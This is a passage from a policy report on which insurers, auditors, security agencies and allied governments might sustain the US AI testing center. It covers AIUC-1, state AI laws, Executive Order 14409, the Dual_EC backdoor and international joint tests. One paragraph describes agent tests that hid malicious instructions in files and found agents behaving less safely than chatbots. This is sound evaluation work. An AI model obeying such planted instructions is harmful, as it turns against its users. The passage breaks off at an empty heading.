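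AIUC ties its insurance to a private standard, AIUC-1. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in the standard, in areas such as security and reliability. Once a company passes an audit against the standard, it can buy insurance for its AI agents, as the voice software company ElevenLabs did, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC therefore has a financial interest in private testing as well as in insurance. When it launched in July 2025, its investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, Fortune (2025) reported.

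### Insurers have built their own testers

Insurers have often paid for measurement. After electricity brought new fire hazards, they funded Underwriters Laboratories to study the risks, write standards and certify products. In 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which now rates cars in crash tests. The Transformer article *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, written by people from AIUC, presents both as models for AI and notes that the highway institute also lobbied for airbags.

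The highway institute did not replace the government's car safety agency, which has published its own crash-test results since the late 1970s. Insurers have also defended a federal safety rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm and other insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not properly justified the withdrawal. The rule would have reduced injuries and therefore claims. The case shows that insurers will defend a rule that saves them money, even against the agency that issued it, but the US center imposes no such rule.

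An insurer-funded AI tester would have less access than the highway institute, which can buy a car from a dealer and crash it. Anyone can buy access to most released AI models, but not to unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models after release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases and worn-out public benchmarks had left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

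A government body can negotiate that access, as the US center has. It can also use classified knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argues that companies rushing to develop capable models can neglect these dangers, so government has to assess them.

Insurers have less use for this weapons work than its importance suggests, because policies limit what they pay. An insurer that sells a policy with a $50 million limit loses at most $50 million on it, even if an attack does $10 billion of damage. Victims, governments and uninsured companies bear the rest. Insurers would also gain nothing from test results that went only to the developer and other agencies. They have a stronger interest than most developers in public reports, particularly reports on hacking.

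### No known insurer campaign for a public tester

No insurer appears to have lobbied for a public AI testing body, though the insurance industry has asked for related measures. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a Senate subcommittee that insurers lacked the loss data to price some AI risks with confidence (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). He called for a national framework of principles and clear rules on liability, but did not ask for a government tester. AIUC recommended in its filing independent checks on risky systems and a common way to classify AI incidents, which private companies could largely provide.

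Insurers lobby for testing when they expect to pay for a product's failures. In February 2026 the trade group NAMIC told Congress that self-driving cars "need to prove they're safe" and supported rigorous oversight and validation of their safety, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026). Self-driving cars will affect a large existing business for car insurers, while few insurers yet earn much from AI policies.

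This might change if several insurers shared the cost of a campaign, as a rough calculation with invented figures suggests. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year in AI premiums and public test reports save it 1% of that, or $5 million over five years. If private tests could replace 80% of the saving, the public tester is worth $1 million to the insurer. A campaign that raised the tester's chance of survival by five percentage points would then be worth $50,000 to the insurer, much less than the $200,000 cost in earlier examples. Ten such insurers would together value the campaign at $500,000, and they already belong to trade groups that can split the cost among members and employ lobbyists.

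### How NIST's framework reaches companies

In January 2023, before the AI Safety Institute existed, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides the work into four functions:

- *Govern*: decide who is responsible for AI risks and set policies.
- *Map*: record where the organisation uses AI and whom it could harm.
- *Measure*: test the systems and track the risks.
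- *Manage*: decide which risks to reduce first and act on them.

A bank might turn these functions into an internal policy and then require its software suppliers, by contract, to follow the framework. The suppliers would have to keep records and test their products or lose the bank's business. Private standards also spread the framework. AIUC-1, for example, draws on it, according to InsurTech Analyst's *InsurTech startup AIUC launches with $15m seed funding*, so a company seeking that certificate also does some of what NIST recommends.

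States can refer to the framework in a *safe harbor*, a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows a named standard. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, includes one. The law bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, including designing a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce these bans, and a company first gets 60 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, it can owe $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it couldn't, plus up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

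Suppose a manager at a company sets up a hiring tool to reject applicants of a particular religion. The company can escape liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the main framework. Under the text, following the profile is not enough unless the company also discovers the violation through the review.

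The Texas rule gives companies little reason to defend NIST, and even less to defend the US center. They can follow "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework. They can also avoid liability without any framework if they find the violation through testing, a complaint or state agency guidelines. If NIST stopped updating its profile, the last edition would still be the most recent one, so companies would lose future improvements but keep the defence.

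A state can easily remove such an incentive, as Colorado did. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it gave a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or a similar one and corrected their violations. Companies had begun to prepare for the act when Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

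Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It still requires companies to keep records and tell people about automated decisions. Without those duties, companies in Colorado need a defence based on NIST's framework much less. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation. The old act never took effect, so no company had used its defence in court or had much to lose from its repeal.

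### Auditors and the shrinking of SB 813

Auditors and evaluation firms have a more direct interest in AI law, because legally required checks create customers for them. California's SB 813 shows their political ambition and its limits. In its 2025 form, the bill would have let the state attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI products. Companies with certified products would have been immune from most lawsuits over personal injury and property damage.

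Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent assessment, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, said Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. Fathom thought it was one of only a handful of organisations that would qualify. The analysis warned that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. Business groups, trial lawyers and consumer advocates opposed the bill, and the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption of due care that a court could set aside.

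By June 2026, the bill no longer included the liability protection and instead proposed a state commission to write standards for auditors. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the audit firm Eticas among the bill's supporters, alongside Fathom and several advocacy groups, but no insurers. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every use of AI.

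Legislators then removed the commission too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 9. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria and procedures for designating *independent verification organizations*, which are private auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit can count as evidence but does not settle the case. Companies may pay the auditors that assess them, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

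| Version of SB 813 | What auditors would have gained |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Clients seeking near-immunity from injury and damage claims |
| April 2025 amendments | Clients seeking a presumption of due care |
| June 2026 | State standards and official recognition |
| September 2026 (law) | Official recognition, with no guaranteed clients |

Auditors have also struggled to win mandatory audits. The Assembly committee listed several California bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, and as of July 2026 the state had not enacted any bill requiring independent AI audits. Industry groups that opposed one proposal called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked adequate standards and resources. This worry about quality is reasonable, but auditors will take longer to develop standards if few companies are required to hire them.

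The prospects for AI auditing improved somewhat in 2026. Illinois legislators passed a bill that would require yearly independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and the governor signalled that he would sign it. CIO Dive reported that California also created a public register of AI auditors through a companion bill to SB 813. Lehane endorsed both California bills on OpenAI's behalf but preferred federal rules for technical assessments, partly because assessors may need highly sensitive information.

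### Allies of a licensing body, rivals of a free tester

Auditors would have reason to defend the US center if it set their standards or licensed them, as some federal bills propose, because they would need it to stay open. The private laboratories that test encryption for NIST depend on the government in this way. But if the center tested every leading model itself at no charge, it would take work from auditors, and they might prefer a smaller center.

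Suppose six developers each paid $2 million a year for a compulsory audit, and three firms split the work equally and kept a quarter of their revenue as profit. Each firm would make $1 million a year, or $4 million over four years. If the firms needed a licence from the center to do this work, a single firm that funded the $200,000 lobbying campaign would just break even. Under SB 813, however, California designates the auditors, so they would lose little if the center closed. A state system can therefore help auditors grow while making them less dependent on a federal body.

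Evaluation firms could still be useful allies to a center that tests models itself. They could check its methods, or study how customers use a model after the center has examined it in isolation. AIUC's filing recommends that kind of study for financial firms' riskier AI systems. This division of labour would let the center concentrate on weapons and unreleased models, where private firms have the most difficulty.

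The four groups differ in what they could lose and in how easily they could act:

| Group | Stake in a public AI tester | Organisation | Political record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large insurers | Small while they can exclude AI, larger for cyber insurers | Strong, through established trade groups | Active on car safety, with no known campaign for a public AI tester |
| Specialist AI insurers | Larger, but some sell private testing too | A few young companies | Requests for independent checks and incident data |
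| Companies using NIST's framework | Small for each company, possibly large in total | Broad trade groups with many other priorities | Support for voluntary standards, opposition to some audit rules |
| Auditors and evaluation firms | Large if they need its licence, small or negative if it competes with them | A small field with non-profit allies | Support for SB 813 |

Large insurers have the money and lobbyists to defend a testing body, but they currently need it least. They could come to depend on it more if competition forced them to cover AI and they used public test results to set prices. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent, since it took about 20 years to grow from a niche product into a standard one. Insurers also competed more on price and breadth of cover than on customers' security, according to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff cited by CSIS. AI insurers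 could likewise build a profitable business without measuring the risk well.

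## National security agencies as patrons and rivals

National security agencies already want somebody to test advanced AI models, while insurers and auditors can mostly do without a public tester for now. The agencies also have more political influence than either group. The most important is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The NSA's support could help keep the US center open, but the agency could also take over the center's work.

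### What a security agency can give and take

Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that civilian testers cannot look up. If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, an agency that tracks foreign hackers can judge whether the method would work against real defences and whether those hackers already have it. Agencies also have computers and buildings cleared for secret work, which testers need when the test questions themselves could help someone build a weapon.

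Security also appeals to both parties. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing because of the growing cyber threat from advanced models, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

Congress rarely cuts intelligence budgets for long. Funding for national intelligence programs fell from $53.9 billion in 2012 to $49.0 billion in 2013, when automatic cuts hit most of the government, but reached $76.5 billion by 2024. Not every security agency is as well protected. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut a third of the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks,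 and proposed taking another $700 million from its budget. The NSA largely escaped such cuts but lost senior leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

A security agency can tell budget officials and congressional committees, often in private, that it needs a testing body's work, though it cannot run a public lobbying campaign for the body. How hard it will argue depends on what it would lose if the body closed. The NSA could replace much of the center's cyber testing with its own, but would have more trouble replacing the center's relations with university researchers, foreign institutes and companies that are wary of a spy agency.

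A close partnership with the NSA also puts those relations at risk. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from a software flaw as long as nobody repairs the flaw. DiMolfetta, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A foreign institute that shares a finding with the US center has to consider who else will see it. Academics also need to publish their results, and secrecy rules may prevent that.

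### The TRAINS Taskforce

The AI Safety Institute, as the US center was then called, found a way to get this help while staying in charge. On November 20, 2024, two months before President Trump returned to office, it formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired the group, and the first members came from four departments:

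- Defense, including the NSA and the Pentagon's digital and AI office
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including CISA
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

Members agreed to share expertise and equipment, develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments. The subjects ranged from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. President Biden had called for this kind of cooperation in a national security memorandum the month before.

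The taskforce survived the change of government and grew to include participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes it as the group, overseen by CAISI, that would evaluate models under that month's agreements with developers. Each member agency had some reason to want CAISI to continue, which may have helped the center survive 2025, but no public evidence shows that any agency argued for keeping it.

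However, the NSA did not need the taskforce to get access to a model. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA and CAISI both had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, while CISA did not. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that by May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models.

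### Executive Order 14409

The White House settled much of that dispute in the NSA's favour. A draft order from May would have had the NSA run classified evaluations and given the government 90 days with each new model. Trump postponed it hours before the planned signing because he feared it would hurt American companies competing with China. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026), a former official who had seen the draft said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that officials now felt ready to test models on their own.

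Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. Under the text in the Federal Register, the process works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
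4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order states that none of this authorizes a compulsory licence. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had opposed the 90-day draft. He said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

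Under the order, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only advises on the design of the benchmark and the voluntary review. The order names officials for the NSA's director to consult before designating a model, but NIST's director is not among them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agencies must carry out the order with existing appropriations and that the order leaves their technical roles unclear.

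CAISI kept part of its role because the benchmark covers only hacking. The order does not assign anyone to test whether a model could help make a chemical or biological weapon, so CAISI could continue that work under its own agreements.

A developer can refuse the review, but the NSA still decides whether its model is "covered". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that companies cannot see or contest the test used to decide this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

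The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable. It argues that a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous is a firmer basis for review than Biden's 2023 order provided. This may be true for hacking, where a test can show whether a break-in succeeded. But a benchmark is a firm basis only if it measures the right thing, and outsiders cannot check whether a secret benchmark does.

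OpenAI has been CAISI's most vocal industry supporter. A day after the company proposed giving the evaluations to CAISI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI still planned to press Trump to give CAISI the job, and that it wanted clearer criteria for when a model crosses the threshold. Because OpenAI can accept either agency, its support gives CAISI only limited protection.

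### The voluntary review since August

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not say what was in it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not released the text by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings. They told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. The government must store the models securely and log who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they plan to release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix a serious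 flaw.

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". DiMolfetta noted that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that any company had yet supplied a model through the new program. OpenAI later said that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the government's standard testing. This suggests that some process was working by then, but it does not show whether the NSA or the center ran the tests.

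Commentators on the left and right doubt that the process is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar view in June, citing the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted those limits but said such a process should not become the long-term default. If these critics are right, developers have the strongest reason to support whichever agency can clear their models for release. Under the order, that is more likely to be the NSA than the center.

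Intelligence officials gained more influence in the autumn. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 5 that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was taking over the White House's AI work. Trump had just announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI security with companies and infrastructure operators. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the project did not include CISA, one of the three agencies that the June order put in charge of the benchmark.

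Some civilian work has remained public. In July NIST launched a platform that grades AI models on data it keeps private (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In October, four months after officials halted CAISI's own reports, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks called DualChem through a partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A partner can therefore publish a test that the center helped with, but such a test is much less useful to a buyer than the center's own finding about a particular model.

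### How banks helped keep the NSA out of civilian standards

NIST and the NSA have competed over civilian computer security before. In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting sensitive government information, some of it unclassified. Officials later visited commercial database companies to ask about their foreign customers, which alarmed the companies and librarians.

Banks had a more practical objection, because they had built equipment around the Data Encryption Standard, a public method that NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, had issued in 1977. In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing the standard and offer secret designs of its own as replacements. The banks protested, and the bureau renewed the standard in 1988. They defended it because replacing it would have cost them money, much as mortgage lenders later defended the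 consumer bureau's rules.

Congress responded to the wider dispute with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act made the bureau, which became NIST the following year, responsible for security standards for the government's sensitive unclassified systems. NIST was to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate but make the decisions itself. The NSA kept control over classified systems.

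NIST had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA, so in practice it often relied on the NSA, whose role under the Computer Security Act of 1987 was supposed to be advisory. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to form a working group, with three members from each, to review proposed standards before the public saw them. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that this agreement appeared to give the NSA much more authority than Congress had intended.

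### The Dual_EC random number generator

NIST later lost much of its credibility because of that reliance. Encryption needs keys that an attacker cannot guess, so computers use generators to produce numbers that look random. In 2006 NIST approved four generators, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted.

Dual_EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which one can multiply a point by a number to reach another point. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of the point *s*Q's x-coordinate, then takes the x-coordinate of *s*P as its next secret. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from *s*Q to *s*. But suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Then

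*d* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*d*Q) = *s*P

Anyone who knows *d* can turn one output into the next secret and predict every number that follows. The smallest version of the generator leaves out 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so an attacker has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this weakness in 2007. They did not claim that anyone knew *d*, but NIST had published the points without showing how the NSA chose them. NIST kept the generator in its standard for years, and a vendor that wanted its implementation certified for federal use had to use the published points.

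In September 2013, newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, including Dual_EC. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default generator in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it held a secret key, although its former research director later called the agency's continued support for the generator regrettable.

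A back door can also serve someone other than its designer. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that somebody had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q, a change that could have let the intruder read traffic customers thought was private.

Within days of the newspaper reports, NIST advised against using Dual_EC and reopened the standard for public comment. It removed the generator from a draft in 2014 and from the final standard in 2015. An outside panel, which included the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. In 2016 NIST published rules committing it to an open process for writing encryption standards.

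NIST also relied more on public competitions, which had worked well around 2000, when it chose a Belgian design for its main encryption standard. In 2016 it invited proposals for encryption that could resist quantum computers. Researchers around the world spent years attacking the 69 entries it accepted, and NIST issued the first three standards in 2024.

Some distrust remained. In 2017, experts from Germany, Japan and Israel were among those who opposed two NSA designs at the International Organization for Standardization, partly because of Dual_EC. In 2022, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA over the new standards. But NIST never came close to closing, and its certification program continued because federal agencies still had to buy certified products. NIST did lose credibility, which took years of open work to repair.

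The 2026 order reverses the 1987 division of labour:

| | Computer Security Act of 1987 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Security of sensitive unclassified federal systems | Hacking ability of advanced AI models |
| Who decides | NIST | The NSA's director |
| Who advises | The NSA | NIST and other agencies |
| Who can check the standard | Anyone, since NIST publishes it | Only people the government allows |

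Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC because NIST had published the design. Outsiders would have a much harder time detecting a mistake in the classified AI benchmark or a decision to set the threshold too high. The NSA may well have better hackers than NIST, but it also has more reason to keep some findings secret.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom has combined civilian and security work differently. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. They said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which disappointed some researchers who considered those safety problems too.

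The institute works with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. These ties began before the institute took its new name. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute in 2023.

In April 2026 Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through the institute. If this is their usual route to unreleased models, they have a reason to want the institute to stay open. The NSA needs the US center less because it can get models directly.

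UK AISI has also continued to publish. In December 2025, ten months after the name change, it released a public report on trends in the abilities and safeguards of advanced models. It therefore seems possible for a testing body to work closely with intelligence agencies and still inform the public. Britain is weaker evidence that the security mission protected the institute, because the institute had already survived a change of governing party in July 2024, when "safety" was still in its name.

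### Protection and publication

There is a fairly strong argument that a security mission helps an AI safety institution survive. The Trump administration came into office dismissing AI safety policy, but it kept the center and built a new testing program once officials could describe the work as defence against hackers. Many politicians will defend that kind of work even though they would never defend a general AI regulator.

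The argument against having security agencies as patrons is that the government may keep the testing but stop publishing the reports. Officials have withheld the framework, the benchmark and most of the center's new findings. Some of this secrecy keeps useful details from attackers, but an official can give the same reason for withholding a finding that would only embarrass a company or the government.

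A rough calculation shows how much secrecy the extra protection could justify. On Lewis's estimates, an agency created by executive action has a 74% chance of lasting four years. The other inputs here are invented. If a civilian center that survived had an 80% chance of still publishing, its chance of both surviving and publishing after four years would be 0.74 × 0.80, or about 59%. If a security mission raised the center's chance of survival to 95%, it would need at least a 62% chance of still publishing to match that. With only a 30% chance of still publishing, the combined figure would be below 29%.

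If the main goal is to fix dangerous flaws, a security mission probably helps, since testers can report a flaw to a developer in secret. But buyers, insurers and outside researchers have little reason to defend a center that produces only secret results.

The NSA's support may also weaken as it builds its testing program. The center would be easier to replace if it became a smaller version of the NSA. Senator Ted Budd, who praised the NSA's expertise in his June letter, asked the administration to let the two agencies work together, partly because CAISI's published findings had warned American businesses about flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd). The new framework excludes open-weight models, which include some of the leading Chinese ones, so the center could still do that work without competing with the NSA.

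## Allied governments and the international network of institutes

Foreign governments also gain from the US center, because some run their own testing bodies that share its methods and staff time. But they have no vote on its budget, and can at most make closing or weakening it more politically damaging or embarrassing for the officials who decide.

### Four ways a foreign partner could help

Sharing work can make it expensive for a government to leave the network. Suppose ten institutes each build one test for $1 million and let the others use it. Each then has ten tests for the price of one. A government that closed its institute would lose access to the other nine tests, and replacing them would cost $9 million, almost the US center's whole yearly budget. This works only if the tests are kept within the network, because a government could close its institute and still use published tests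 for free.

A government that withdraws from a formal agreement faces some embarrassment because it has to explain itself to its partners. The embarrassment is small if the partners don't complain, and they may well keep quiet when they also need that government's help with trade or defence.

Reliance on another country's test results could matter more. If the European Union accepted an American test in place of its own, American developers would avoid a second test, which would give them a reason to defend the American tester at home. No two governments appear to have such an arrangement for advanced AI models yet.

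Officials can also argue that a country without a testing institute lets other countries write the rules. Testing methods tend to become standards, and a government with no testers has few experts to send to standards meetings. This argument can persuade politicians who care little about allies, but it is a limited defense, because a country could keep its standards experts and still stop testing its own companies' models.

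### The US-UK agreement of 2024

The American and British institutes began working together formally in April 2024 under a memorandum of understanding between their governments. The institutes would develop a common approach to testing and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to the British engineering institution IET. Because the agreement was only a memorandum, neither side faced a penalty for leaving.

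The agreement led to tests of two models within the year. According to the institutes' summary, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that came out in October. They then tested OpenAI's o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release in December. NIST describes the o1 tests as "separate but complementary". Each institute could compare its methods with the other's, but either could have tested the model alone.

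In September 2025 the two governments signed a broader technology agreement that promised closer work between CAISI and UK AISI, including staff exchanges. The United States suspended the whole agreement three months later over trade disputes unrelated to testing. Including a testing partnership in a larger deal can raise its status, but it also lets negotiators on other subjects use it as leverage.

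### Ten members and three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its mission statement (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. According to MeriTalk, $3.8 million of that was to come from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid.

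The members have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test models consistently.

| Results published | Leaders | What members tested | Main lesson | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 on maths, reading and multilingual questions | Small changes in method can alter scores a lot | One of three testers |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK | Open models in ten languages, plus hacking tests | Human speakers caught errors that automated graders missed | Input and analysis |
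| July 2025 | Singapore and the UK | AI agents in nine languages, plus hacking tests | Agents behaved less safely than chatbots had | Not among the listed participants |

According to Singapore AISI, the members used tests in the first exercise that they knew were probably too easy, because they wanted to practise working together. For the second, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) produced 6,000 translated prompts. Automated grading made the results look fairly similar across languages, but native speakers found mistakes in the grading, particularly in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), does not list the United States among the participants.

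The third exercise shows how the members divide the work. The testers adapted English tasks for agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file it had to read. Members translated the tasks, Singapore ran them with simulated tools, and people fluent in each language judged what the agent did.

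The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents' best pass rates in any language were about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of conversations. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only rough. The AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers on 23% and 28% of cases. In the hacking tests, faults in the simulated computers affected 13 to 40% of the tasks that agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

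If Kenya left, the network would lose its Kiswahili speakers and a set of fraud tasks that Kenya wrote. The American institute was easier to replace in these exercises, since several members speak English and most of the models were free to download. The exercises did not require its main advantages, which are access to unreleased American models and to government weapons experts.

In December 2025 the UK government announced that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The United States remained a member. It had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, so the network's new name may have made it easier for the Americans to stay, although the British government attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities.

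The network was still active in 2026. Early in the year, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what members agreed on, including that evaluators should publish enough about their methods for others to repeat their tests. Members had not settled how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities. In July they met in Seoul and finished their first guidance for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that the guidance builds on a NIST document, so American methods can still shape international practice.

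### Britain's institute and its supporters

UK AISI is the US center's strongest partner. The British government gave the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, £100 million in 2023. By 2025 the institute advertised a budget of about £66 million a year, eight or nine times the American center's, and more than 100 technical staff. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg called the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

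The AI Security Institute's legal position is much weaker than its budget. It is a directorate of a government department, so ministers can still reorganise it, and developers can refuse to give it models. In 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle, a Reuters journalist, that the government would consider regulation if that became a better way to keep access to models. By October he was resisting pressure to legislate and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

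The AI Security Institute's most powerful supporter is the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In a letter that Burnham's office published on November 30, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham quoted that warning to a parliamentary committee the same day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI in 2027, with independent verification among its principles. Burnham would find it awkward to close the institute after building a foreign policy on its advice, but a successor might not.

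Some members of Parliament would probably defend it too. In a September letter, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter shows that many legislators worry about advanced AI, though some might prefer a regulator to a voluntary tester.

Britain also has companies that test AI or check how organisations use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put this industry at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. They want the institute to help set requirements for firms that test AI for the government, and a separate accreditation body to certify those firms. Firms that trained their staff to meet the requirements would have a stake in the institute. At present, most firms in the industry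 could carry on without the institute, and its free testing software, Inspect, would remain available even if the institute closed.

### The EU AI Office

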